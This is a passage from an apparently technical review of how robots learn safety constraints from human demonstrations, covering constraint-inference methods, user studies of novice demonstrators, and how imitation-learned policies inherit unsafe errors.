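Detours on a table are small. If the cup has to travel 1.2 metres and the person swings it 30 centimetres to the side to avoid a laptop, the path becomes about 12 per cent longer. If the person's ordinary movements may also be 12 per cent longer than necessary, we can infer nothing about the laptop from the detour. The excess can be much larger when we measure time instead of distance, as the slow joystick users in the study by Vanc and colleagues illustrate.

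Assuming a smaller excess doesn't solve the problem. If the table is empty but the person's path is more than 10 per cent longer than the straight route because the arm is awkward to push, an algorithm that allows for only 10 per cent excess will wrongly treat the straight route as dangerous. The true excess can't be calculated from the demonstration, because the length of the best safe route depends on the unknown hazard. Measuring how people move the arm across an empty table would give an estimate, provided they move equally efficiently near a hazard.

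The method can also replace the sharp cut-off with probabilities. When people steered a car in a driving simulator, the paper treated any path with a cost below 90 per cent of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe. Above that level, the probability of being unsafe fell steadily, reaching zero when the path's cost equalled the demonstration's. If cost is path length and the demonstration is a 12-metre detour, a route of 11.4 metres would be unsafe with probability one half. The resulting map had the largest error of all the paper's experiments, as expected, because some labels were wrong.

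The person's objective may be unknown too. Someone pushing a heavy robot arm may be minimising effort when the algorithm assumes they are minimising distance. In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that estimating costs and constraints together is difficult and often ambiguous. They first learn the cost from demonstrations that the hazard doesn't affect, then learn the constraint from demonstrations that avoid the hazard. Somebody has to know about the hazard to sort the demonstrations this way, so the procedure can't uncover hazards that a lay operator has missed.

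### Choosing the most likely constraint

An algorithm can also look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a set of forbidden states and actions, $C$, to the noisily rational model. A path that breaks $C$ has probability zero, and any other path has probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},$$

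where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted paths. Forbidding an attractive path makes $Z(C)$ smaller and every remaining path more likely. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the person did.

Suppose that, without any constraint, a person would carry a cup over a laptop's keyboard on 70 per cent of trips, close beside the laptop on 20 per cent, and far round it on 10 per cent. In ten trips, they go far round every time. The probability of this is one in ten billion if there is no constraint, about one in 59,000 if only the keyboard route is forbidden, and one if both shorter routes are forbidden. The likelihood is therefore highest for forbidding both, although the person may have had nothing against passing close beside the laptop.

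If they cut across the keyboard on just one of the ten trips, the algorithm cannot learn a constraint against that route, even though the other nine trips avoided it. Scobee and Sastry stress that every demonstration must respect a constraint perfectly, or the algorithm may learn a weaker set of constraints. The parameter $\beta$ allows for clumsy routes but not for a single violation. The grid method has the same weakness, because it treats every demonstrated square as safe.

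With lay operators, unsafe demonstrations matter more than inefficient ones, which only leave the algorithm uncertain. A person who doesn't know that the robot's elbow sweeps over a shelf won't steer around it, and if they record ten demonstrations, the algorithm will learn from all ten that the space over the shelf is safe.

Inferred constraints can also mix rules with physical limits. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 kilometres an hour, and the algorithm narrows the model using one car's behaviour. That car may stay below 100 because of a speed limit and accelerate gently because its engine is weak, and both appear as constraints. With a robot arm, the limits of the demonstrator's strength or reach could appear as constraints too.

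*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to systems where actions have uncertain results. The extended method estimates the demonstrator's risk tolerance together with the constraint, because someone who accepts a small chance of a spill may still care about the limit.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also starts from this likelihood. It describes the original search as a greedy one that begins with no constraints and repeatedly adds whichever raises the likelihood most. Methods in this family now often represent the constraint with a neural network and can work without equations for the robot's motion. They typically train a policy under the current constraint, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, revise the constraint and repeat. The policy has to try out actions during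 training, and some of those trials could be dangerous on a real robot.

### What several tasks add

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a constraint learned from one task tends to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. For example, if a person only carries cups from the sink to the desk, the constraint may forbid most of the kitchen because they had no reason to go there. They propose learning a single constraint from several tasks that have different goals but the same safety rules. If someone crosses the kitchen to reach the fridge in another task, the constraint can't forbid the floor they crossed.

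They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation, and the algorithm had to learn where the walls were. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and averaging them, or taking the strictest value at each point, also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

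To find the exact constraint, the algorithm needs as many different demonstrated policies as there are combinations of state and action. A small world with 100 states and 4 actions would need 400. Each policy must be the best for its task and reach the limit exactly, and none may be a mixture of the others.

Kim and colleagues consider this goal too ambitious and prove a weaker result. If the demonstrated tasks are a random sample of the tasks the robot will face later, and the true constraint is among the candidates, the robot will on average be almost as safe as the demonstrator on new tasks. The number of tasks required grows as

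$$K \propto \frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N}{p},$$

where $T$ is the length of a task in steps, $\epsilon$ the tolerated error, $N$ the number of candidate constraints and $p$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling the length of the tasks or halving the error quadruples the number of tasks, while doubling the number of candidates adds only a little.

The guarantee covers the average over tasks. If one task in a hundred involves a child reaching for the cup, the robot can behave badly in that task and still have a good average. The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator, so it offers little protection from a hazard that the demonstrator ignored.

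However, this approach doesn't require the demonstrator to be efficient. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the actions of their simulated expert, the algorithm didn't recover the exact constraint, but the learned policy was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward. This is encouraging for clumsy operators who know the hazards, although their errors may be less random than the added noise.

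A method by Lindner and colleagues from the same year requires even less, because the robot doesn't need to know what the person was trying to achieve. The demonstrations still have to be safe. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the robot treats everything it has not seen as unsafe and only mixes demonstrated behaviours. This restriction may make it do very badly on a new task.

### Counterfactual KKT

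*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents Counterfactual KKT, a method designed to learn constraints from safe recordings alone, without risky trials or equations for the robot's motion. The method combines three components.

The first is a model of the robot's motion, a neural network trained on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.

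The second is a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, that hold at the best point within a limit. Let $c(x)$ be zero or negative where state $x$ is safe and positive where it is unsafe. Leaving out the robot's motion, the conditions are

$$\nabla r(x) = \lambda \nabla c(x), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad c(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0.$$

If the person could still gain reward by moving, the direction of greatest gain must lead straight into the forbidden region. If no limit blocks the person, $\lambda$ is zero and moving must offer no further gain. So if a cup turns 10 centimetres from the laptop, although a closer path would be shorter, this suggests a limit at 10 centimetres. A second neural network learns a function $c$ that roughly satisfies these conditions on the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions to one time step at a time, because training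 on whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

The third component generates the examples of danger that the demonstrations lack. The algorithm takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, makes 64 random variations of its actions, and uses the motion model to predict where each would lead. It scores each variation by adding the reward along the way to an estimate of the reward still obtainable from the final state. If a variation scores better than the original, the algorithm trains $c$ to label it unsafe. This is the old argument about higher-reward paths, except that a learned model predicts the paths and no robot carries them out.

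Zhang and colleagues prove that a variation that scores better than the demonstration must break the constraint if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the predictions of motion and future reward are exact. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the labels against the true constraints in five simulated walking tasks, and found that 92 to 100 per cent of the selected variations contained a violation. Some tasks required looking several steps ahead. When the constraint limited the robot's position, none of the selected variations broke it at the first step, but 83 per cent were breaking it at the last.

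In four simulated mazes, the researchers scored each method's predicted obstacles by dividing the area they shared with the true obstacles by the total area covered by either. Counterfactual KKT scored 0.71 on average, while ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also learns from fixed recordings, scored 0.43. A planner spent 14 to 21 per cent of its time inside real obstacles when it used ICSDICE's maps, and 4 to 9 per cent when it used Counterfactual KKT's.

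In the walking tasks, Zhang and colleagues counted how many steps of a 1,000-step run broke the hidden limit:

| Simulated robot and limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

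ICSDICE had an advantage because it learned the constraint using 200,000 extra recorded steps, some of them unsafe. Both methods then used those steps, filtered through the learned constraint, to train the final policy. Even with the better method, the walker exceeded its speed limit about 7 per cent of the time.

Computer programs produced all the expert demonstrations. The method assumes that demonstrators obey every limit and that no small change would improve what they did. If a lay operator hesitates for a second beside the kettle, a version without the pause scores better, so the algorithm may label that harmless version unsafe. The method also needs a formula for the reward. When the researchers replaced the formula with a learned approximation, the four-legged robot with the joint-speed limit exceeded that limit on 67 to 89 steps per run, up from 15.

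### The cost of a wrong constraint

A learned constraint can forbid too much or too little. Both errors occurred when Zhang and colleagues gave two algorithms the form of a limit and had them estimate only its position. A four-legged robot had to stay to the right of −3 on a line. Their own method put the limit at −2.05, which forbade nearly a metre of safe ground, while ICSDICE put it at −3.99, which allowed nearly a metre of forbidden ground.

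Removing parts of Counterfactual KKT made the learned constraints more extreme, either too strict or too loose. When trained only on the imagined violations, the constraint rejected every step in the comparison data, and the two-legged runner broke no limits because it hardly moved. When trained only on the optimality conditions, the constraint on the four-legged robot's forward speed accepted 99 per cent of steps although only 77 per cent were safe, so more than a fifth of the accepted steps were unsafe.

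Counting violations can therefore make a useless constraint look perfect, and counting completed tasks can do the same for a dangerous one. The two errors also differ in severity. If a shortcut has a 1 per cent chance of ruining a laptop worth 1,000 points, taking it loses 10 points on average. A detour that loses 2 points is therefore better, even though it will usually be unnecessary. How bad an accident would be can't be determined from a person's recordings, so somebody has to supply that figure separately. By default, Rickenbach and colleagues deliberately overestimate the unsafe region to be cautious.

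### Limits that depend on the robot

A car speeding towards a tree two metres away has not crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. Control engineers call the set of all such states, together with the crash itself, a *backward reachable tube*. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) claim in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning recovers this larger set instead of the location of the tree.

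A driver who never crashes never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Avoiding the tree therefore leads to exactly the same driving as avoiding the whole tube of such states, and no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish the two. If the demonstrator also visits every other state at least occasionally, the states missing from the recordings are exactly those in the tube, so an algorithm that forbids whatever is missing will learn the tube.

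Qadri and colleagues tested this on two simulated cars driving around a round obstacle, using about 200 start and goal pairs. One car could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the tube they had calculated from the physics, and it was larger for the less agile car. The errors came partly from areas the demonstrations hardly covered.

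The claim holds, with two qualifications. First, it applies only to algorithms that forbid whatever the demonstrator avoided. The grid method of *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* instead counts a square as certainly unsafe only if every possible explanation requires it to be unsafe, so squares that might be either the tree or the approach to it remain undecided. Second, Scobee and Sastry had already built the idea into their algorithm, which also forbids any action that leads with certainty to a dead end, and then any action that leads to one of those.

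The tube is also the best case, because it requires a demonstrator who goes everywhere that is safe. A lay operator's ten trips across a table cover far less. The states missing from those trips include the tube and much harmless space that the person had no reason to enter.

Because the tube depends on how quickly the robot can stop, a constraint learned on one robot may not suit another, or the same robot with a different load. An arm moving at 60 centimetres a second needs 6 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. With a full cup, it might have to brake five times more gently and would need 30 centimetres. If the arm learned its constraint from demonstrations with full cups, it will slow down for the laptop much too early when it carries nothing.

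Transferring a constraint the other way, from an agile system to a sluggish one, can be dangerous. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned on a very agile system suits a sluggish one, but they assume the planner looks ahead with the right model of the sluggish system. A simple safety check that brakes at the learned boundary would leave the arm 6 centimetres to stop when it needs 30. People who film themselves carrying a cup create this mismatch whenever their hands can stop faster than the robot's arm.

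For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on systems with different dynamics and keeping only the region that all the learned constraints forbid. With margins of 6 centimetres from one system and 30 from another, the overlap would come closer to the laptop itself. Places that nobody visited on any of the systems would still be forbidden, whether or not they were dangerous.

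## User studies of how novices demonstrate

Inferring limits from detours works only if demonstrators move fairly efficiently and avoid danger. The noisily rational model also assumes that their mistakes follow a particular random pattern. To find out how well people without robot training meet these conditions, researchers record volunteers teaching a robot arm something simple.

### Twenty-seven people and a button

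Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, asked 27 people to teach a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, to press a button. Participants guided the robot's right arm by hand to nine targets on an easily reached face of a cardboard box, then to nine on another face, which required steering the arm around the box in a tight space. They did each set three times and repeated the whole session on another day, for a total of 108 demonstrations per person. The experimenter gave no advice on how to teach, because the researchers wanted to see people's first contact with the robot.

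The researchers scored each set of nine demonstrations by training a small statistical model on it. The model generated a new path to each target, and a path counted as a success if the robot reached the target without hitting the box or itself. On the first day 70 per cent of the paths succeeded, rising to 88 per cent on the second. The average was 73 per cent for the hard face and 86 per cent for the easy one. With 49 new targets on each face, the gap widened to 62 per cent for the hard face against 86 per cent for the easy one.

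Twelve people scored above 80 per cent on the first day, and Sakr and colleagues call them fast adapters. The other 15, the slow adapters, improved from 60 to 86 per cent and nearly caught up. Some of that improvement is probably an artefact of sorting people by their first-day scores, because anyone who does badly one day partly through bad luck will tend to do better the next. The rise for all 27 people together doesn't have this problem.

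Experience with robots was a poor predictor of who would do well. Six of the ten participants who reported some experience were fast adapters, compared with six of the 17 who reported none. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the experienced group would appear by chance about one time in five.

An older benchmark found a clearer effect of expertise, but its evidence is weaker. For *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited nine people from Georgia Tech's computer science and engineering community. Three had no experience with robots, three had worked with robots but not robot arms, and three had taught robots by hand before. Each guided a robot arm through four tasks, such as closing the lid of a box and drawing an S on a whiteboard. The researchers trained four algorithms on each person's demonstrations,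 and crowd workers rated videos of 720 resulting robot runs. Runs based on the most experienced group's demonstrations scored significantly higher than those based on the least experienced group's, while the middle group didn't differ significantly from either. But the 240 runs at each level came from only three people's demonstrations, so one unusually neat or clumsy person could account for much of the difference.

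Novices can do much worse than experts when the interface is difficult. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices succeeded in 320 of 600 trials (53%) with a remotely controlled robot hand, and experts in 360 of 400 (90%).

The button study measures safety only through the success rate. A path that stops two centimetres short of the button and a path that drives the arm into the box each count as one failure. The success rate also doesn't show how often people hit the box while teaching, because the researchers calculated collisions for the paths the model generated.

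### Measuring consistency

In *Consistency Matters* (2024), Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues later looked for signs of demonstration quality that could be checked before training a robot. In the first of two experiments, 24 people guided a PR2 to buttons on a box, again on two days. The participants very likely overlap with those in the earlier study, because both papers give the same ethics approval number and average age, so this experiment is probably not new evidence about people. In the second experiment, 30 people guided a UR5, a common industrial arm, to pick up a bottle, pass it under an obstacle and set it down. A third of them had never physically interacted with a robot.

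The researchers calculate ten numbers for every demonstration:

- three path lengths: how far the gripper travels, how far it rotates, and how far the joints turn
- two measures of jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes, for the gripper and for the joints
- the curvature of the gripper's path
- the effort in the joints
- manipulability, or how freely the arm could move on from its current pose
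- the distance between the joints and the ends of their travel
- legibility, or how early an onlooker could guess the target (only for the buttons, since the bottle had only one destination).

To measure consistency, the researchers take the range of each metric $Q_k$ over a set of one person's demonstrations $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$:

$$r_k = \max_i Q_k(\tau_i) - \min_i Q_k(\tau_i).$$

If someone's smoothest demonstration has a jerk score of 20 and their roughest has 65, the range is 45. Path length would vary even for a perfect demonstrator, because the buttons lie at different distances, but everybody faced the same buttons. A clustering algorithm then grouped the sets of demonstrations with similar ranges, forming two groups, without using data on how well a robot learned from them. Models trained on the consistent sets succeeded 76 per cent of the time with the buttons, and models trained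 on the inconsistent sets succeeded 24 per cent of the time. With the bottle, the average scores were 79 and 25 per cent.

Sakr and colleagues also claim that their metrics predict 70 per cent of task success rates in the first experiment and 89 per cent in the second. This might sound as if the metrics could tell, seven times out of ten, whether a robot will succeed. In fact, the two figures are values of $R^2$, the share of the variation in success rates that a regression accounts for:

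$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y$ is the success rate for one set of demonstrations, $\hat{y}$ is the regression's estimate of it, and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all sets. An $R^2$ of 0.70 means that the regression's squared errors add up to 30 per cent of what they would be if we guessed $\bar{y}$ for every set.

These figures describe the data used to fit the regression and would probably be lower for new people. The fitting procedure chose from the ranges, the consistency label, their squares and the products of every pair. For the bottle, that makes about 65 candidate terms for 60 data points, so some will fit by luck. The procedure kept 15. A standard correction for the number of terms kept lowers the two values to 0.64 and 0.85, but it doesn't account for those the procedure tried and dropped. The individual coefficients are also hard to believe.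 In the button experiment, the label "consistent" raises the estimate for demonstrated buttons and lowers it for new ones, although consistent sets did far better on both.

The simple two-group split deserves more trust because it involves a single yes-or-no variable. By our calculation from the reported test statistics, it accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation with the buttons and 43 per cent with the bottle. Consistency therefore helps predict whether a robot will learn a task, but less well than the headline figures suggest.

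Consistency is a much worse guide to safety, because someone whose demonstrations always pass too close to a laptop is consistent too. None of the ten metrics refers to an obstacle or a bystander. In their earlier paper, Sakr and colleagues warned that people may keep repeating the same errors because they don't understand what the robot learns.

The bottle experiment measured something close to safety, since participants had to avoid spilling, but the researchers combined this measure with task success in a single score. If the robot picks up the bottle, half the score depends on picking it up and placing it, and half on how steadily it moves. A robot therefore scores 0.5 if it delivers the bottle while shaking it as badly as possible, and 0.75 if it carries the bottle perfectly but puts it in the wrong place. The score also has no term for hitting the obstacle, although the experimenter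 told participants to avoid it.

### Detours that are not random

Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, examined how people go wrong within a single demonstration. They used recordings of 40 passers-by in the atrium of a university building. Each person had up to three minutes to practise with an Xbox controller, then one attempt at making a robot arm pick up a jar of toppings and pour some onto an ice cream. Two robotics experts replayed the recordings in a simulator and marked every stretch that didn't lead straight to the goal, and a third expert checked their labels. They sorted these "sidetracks" into four types:

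- *Exploration*: trying out several directions of movement, often at the start, without getting on with the task.
- *Mistake*: a movement that contributes nothing to the task or sets it back.
- *Alignment*: moving back and forth near an object and ending up closer to it.
- *Pause*: at least one second without any input.

The average demonstration contained more than 14 sidetracks, which took up about 48 per cent of the recorded time. Sidetracks also occurred in successful demonstrations, as 33 of the 40 people completed the task.

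That much inefficiency is a problem for a method that infers danger from detours. If all the sidetracks were avoidable, the average demonstration would take about 1.9 times as long as it had to. From an 84-second demonstration, the average length here, the method could then infer that a route is unsafe only if the route takes less than about 44 seconds. Measuring distance instead of time would help somewhat because pauses add no distance, but pauses would still be a problem for Counterfactual KKT.

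Researchers often imitate novices by adding random noise to an expert's movements. Fang and colleagues argue that this is a bad imitation because novices' sidetracks (explorations, mistakes and pauses) depend on what the person is doing. As part of their evidence, they report that 52 per cent of explorations, 59 per cent of mistakes and 38 per cent of pauses happened within four seconds of a change from one phase of the task to the next. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper describes the window both as four seconds to either side of a change and as four seconds in total. The recordings average 84 seconds and contain six changes. If the window extends four seconds to either side, the six windows cover up to 57 per cent of the recording, and sidetracks scattered at random would fall inside them about as often. If the window is four seconds in total, the six windows cover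 29 per cent, and the sidetracks do cluster around the changes.

The researchers also found that 73 per cent of alignments began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the ice cream cup. This is partly true by definition, since a movement counts as an alignment only if it brings the robot closer to its target.

The demonstrations differed most clearly from random noise in how people used the controller. In 75 per cent of the time steps in which the robot moved, they moved it in only one direction or rotated it about only one axis. This made their paths something like staircases, whereas noise added to an expert's path shakes the arm in all directions at once. Each button or stick controlled one kind of movement, and combining them takes more concentration. Fang and colleagues studied only one interface, so they can't show that another would have removed the pattern, but Vanc and colleagues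 also saw more segmented paths with a joystick than with hand guidance.

Averaging over more people doesn't remove a shared habit like this. Suppose everyone who steers a cup of coffee with such a controller first lowers it to table height and then slides it across. Their average path also runs along the table, past the laptop's keyboard, and an algorithm that treats errors as random will infer that people prefer to carry the cup low.

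Each person gave only one demonstration, so the recordings can't show how consistent anyone was. Fang and colleagues recorded whether people completed the task, but their categories don't distinguish dangerous movements from merely useless ones.

### Hand guidance, joysticks and gestures

The eight participants in the study by Vanc and colleagues used three interfaces for the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of replays that reached the goal and the average length of a demonstration.

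| Task | Moving the arm by hand | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

The times differ much more clearly than the success rates. Each percentage for the peg and the cable is based on 16 demonstrations, so the gap between 58 and 49 per cent is only one or two demonstrations. Participants rated the mental demand of hand guidance at 1.7 out of 7, against 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures, though Vanc and colleagues call their questionnaire results exploratory. Five of the eight participants had never guided a robot by hand, and seven had never steered one with gestures.

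They replayed recordings without training a policy. *How to Train Your Robots?* trained policies, but on data from a single person who had practised equally with all the interfaces and recorded 100 demonstrations per task with each. Data from hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. Hand-guidance data did worse for pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle, because the recording held positions but no forces, and the first replay didn't press hard enough. Mixing hand guidance with virtual-reality control raised success with the glass from 70 to 75 per cent, which is one more success in 20 trials.

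This study had 12 other participants, all computer science or engineering students, and half rated themselves experts at training robot policies. They had to supply five successful demonstrations with each interface. The researchers left the six non-experts' recordings out of their analysis of data quality because the recordings were too noisy and differed too much from person to person. The study's conclusions about which interface gives clean data therefore apply to experts. The researchers did not measure safety.

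The interface also affects which parts of the robot a person controls. Someone who guides an arm by hand sets the position of every joint, and Vanc and colleagues note that this requires attention to the whole arm, not just the gripper. With the Xbox controller in the ice cream task, people moved only the gripper, and software worked out the joint angles. If the elbow sweeps over a shelf, the person did not choose that movement, and the recording doesn't show whether they would mind it.

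### Counting unsafe demonstrations

Vanc and colleagues judged roughly 4 per cent of demonstrations unsafe, which is the only figure in these studies for how often novices demonstrate something dangerous. As guidance before recording, the researchers had participants do the tasks with their own hands and gave them a few practical rules, such as not touching the camera mount.

The figure is very uncertain. Seven out of 168 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 8 per cent if the demonstrations were independent, but they came from only eight people, so the real uncertainty is larger. One careless participant could account for all seven, and the researchers don't break the number down by person or interface. They also let participants repeat a demonstration in about 3 per cent of cases and discarded the earlier attempt. If some of the discarded attempts were unsafe, the true share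 is higher.

The figure covers only possible damage to equipment, not harm to people. Unsafe demonstrations also have little effect on the published success rates, because the researchers calculated success over replays and ran each unsafe demonstration only once, compared with at least three times for every other demonstration.

Rana and colleagues also asked about safety, but they asked crowd workers who watched the robot afterwards. The workers had seen the same instructions as the demonstrators, which described the goal of each task. They rated how far they agreed that the robot had completed its task "efficiently and safely", and anyone who didn't strongly agree could mark the run as incomplete, inefficient or unsafe. They marked runs as unsafe when, for instance, the robot hit the table. The algorithm was at least partly the cause in these cases, since one of the four generated long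 and unpredictable paths when the robot started far from its target. Rana and colleagues report a significant difference between the most and least experienced demonstrators in how often workers chose "inefficient", but no such result for "unsafe".

### Are laboratory tasks too easy?

People who press buttons on a cardboard box for an hour may not behave as they would at home. The tasks are deliberately easy. Sakr and colleagues chose button pressing because it takes practice with the robot but no specialist knowledge, which isolates skill with the robot from the other things a lay operator may lack. Even in the laboratory, people did worse on harder tasks, such as those involving the far side of the box or the cable, and a cluttered kitchen is presumably harder still.

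The setting is also artificial. In *Consistency Matters*, the experimenter asked participants in the button-pressing task to imagine they had brought a robot home and wanted to teach it a task. But none of the participants' own belongings were on the table, and an experimenter returned the arm to its starting position after every attempt. In the bottle task, participants said "open" or "close" and the experimenter operated the gripper.

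Laboratory studies can also underestimate how well people would do at home. An owner could practise for weeks, whereas most of these participants had an hour or two, and many improved considerably from one day to the next. Single-session studies are therefore better evidence of how people perform at first than of what they can learn to do.

The samples are also narrow. Participants in the button study were 22 years old on average, and 21 of the 27 were men. The bottle study had 24 men among its 30 participants. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025), a study of longer tasks, 13 of the 16 participants were men. Fourteen had no experience of learning from demonstration, but only nine had never interacted with a robot. That study, the modality study and the one by Vanc and colleagues report age ranges, and none included anyone over 40. Older people, who are among the expected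 users of household robots, might find a stiff arm much harder to push.

I don't think these objections matter much for handling errors such as hesitation, poor alignment and wasted movement. These errors appeared with different robots, tasks and interfaces, and also among people who happened to be walking through an atrium. The exact rates would differ at home, but I would be surprised if the errors disappeared.

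The objection is much stronger for safety. The obstacles in these experiments were either in plain sight, like the cardboard box, or pointed out by the researchers. Participants in the bottle study knew about the obstacle and the spill line before they began. A person at home would have to notice, without being told, that a hot pan is within reach of the robot's elbow. Even if few demonstrations are unsafe after a briefing, we can't infer how many would be unsafe without one.

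## Experiments on what learned policies inherit

Novices' hesitations and slips do harm only if they affect the robot's behaviour, as when a policy copies them. A policy can also go wrong because the demonstrator left out a situation that the robot will meet, reacted to something that the robot's sensors miss, or acted in a way that happened to coincide with an irrelevant detail of the scene. Researchers have tested all four problems by training policies on recorded demonstrations and counting the resulting errors.

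### Copied errors

Behaviour cloning adjusts a policy $\pi$ until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. It minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a|s),$$

where the sum runs over every recorded pair of state $s$ and action $a$. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an action was a good idea. If someone bumps the table on every trip, a policy that bumps the table scores better than one that doesn't.

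For *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations from five people aged 31 to 61, none with a gaming or technical background. After a brief tutorial, each recorded 10 to 20 demonstrations in a simulator, steering the robot by pushing and twisting a desktop knob. In one task, the robot had to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Long tasks tired the participants, and many recordings contained serious errors that nobody had asked them to make. The researchers report that training on such data often produced policies that never completed the task.

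In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) looked for policies that complete a task but damage things along the way, which is harder to spot than an unfinished task. They gave every object in a household simulator a health score that starts at 100 and falls with hard impacts, excessive heat or spilled liquid. Human operators demonstrated five tasks by remote control, such as wiping a counter and putting a cereal box on a shelf among bottles and glasses. For half of the recordings, a live display showed the operators each object's health. A policy trained on all the counter-wiping recordings finished the task every time, but only 35 per cent of its runs kept every score above 95.

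The same thing happened on a real robot arm, with two tasks and 20 trials per method. Policies trained on recordings made without the health display completed 14 trials, only one of them safely, and 15 trials involved unsafe behaviour such as toppling a bottle or spilling water on a laptop. Policies trained on the full set of recordings, minus every one in which an object's health had dropped below 95, completed 15 trials, 13 of them safely, and behaved unsafely in three. The two methods would have looked about equal if only completed trials had been counted.

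Balaji and colleagues don't describe their operators' experience, so we can't use their result to compare lay operators with experts. It does show that a robot can learn to hit fragile objects from demonstrations, even when the people recording them can see those objects on a screen.

### Situations nobody demonstrated

A policy that copies demonstrations is most reliable in the states that the demonstrator visited. A small error takes the robot slightly outside those states, where its next action is less reliable and can take it farther away. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes these compounding errors as a common weakness of behaviour cloning, especially in long tasks.

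Suppose a policy has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated states, and never returns once it has left. On average, it spends about 5 steps outside those states in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. The expected number is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of leaving at each step and $T$ is the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task almost quadruples the time spent outside the demonstrated states.

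One drawback of skilled demonstrators is that they rarely make errors, so they rarely show how to recover from them. Novices show recoveries more often. In one recording of a coffee task that Sojib and colleagues analysed, the first half went badly, but the robot then nudged the pod upright and finished the task. They suggest that future algorithms should find and keep such recoveries.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that much can go wrong even when a robot learns from demonstrations without errors. The researchers assembled 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each of 200 simulated household tasks, using an automatic motion planner with an option for people to steer the robot. A program checked every step against written rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it and never toppling an object. The researchers kept only recordings that completed the task and broke no rule.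 They used these to fine-tune four existing robot models, which choose actions from camera images and a written instruction.

The fine-tuned models still broke a rule in 21 to 42 per cent of the runs in which they touched a relevant object. Among the runs that completed the task, 6 to 21 per cent broke a rule on the way. Training on safe examples did help. For the best model, the share of violation-free runs among those in which it touched something rose from 46 to 79 per cent. (The models looked 78 to 83 per cent safe before fine-tuning, but in at least half of those safe runs they never touched a relevant object.)

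Peng and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations from 8 to 40 per task, but the rate of safe completion stayed near zero on tasks that involved putting an object in a drawer. They suggest that the robot may need recordings of near-failures and recoveries rather than more demonstrations of the same kind. The comparison covered only one model and two families of tasks, so it doesn't rule out that thousands of demonstrations per task would work.

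*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) tests an algorithm that deliberately pushes the expert towards danger during demonstrations, so that the recordings include near-failures and corrections. Stronger pushes led to policies with fewer collisions, while random pushes improved neither safety nor performance. One comparison algorithm, trained on ordinary demonstrations, collided more often when given more data, because it began to copy the expert's direct routes through clutter. The method is hard to use with lay operators because the demonstrator must be able to recover from the pushes, and the algorithm can only push towards a danger that somebody has already specified.

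### A hazard that arises once in 1,000 runs

Some situations are so rare that they never appear in the recordings, which leaves the robot with no example of what to do. If a hazard arises independently with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it never arises in $n$ demonstrations is $(1-p)^n$. For a hazard that arises once in 1,000 runs on average, such as a child reaching for the cup, the chance that 100 demonstrations all miss it is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent.

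The same arithmetic applies to testing the finished robot. If it completes 100 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because a robot with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without one. After $n$ runs without a violation, the upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence is approximately $3/n$.

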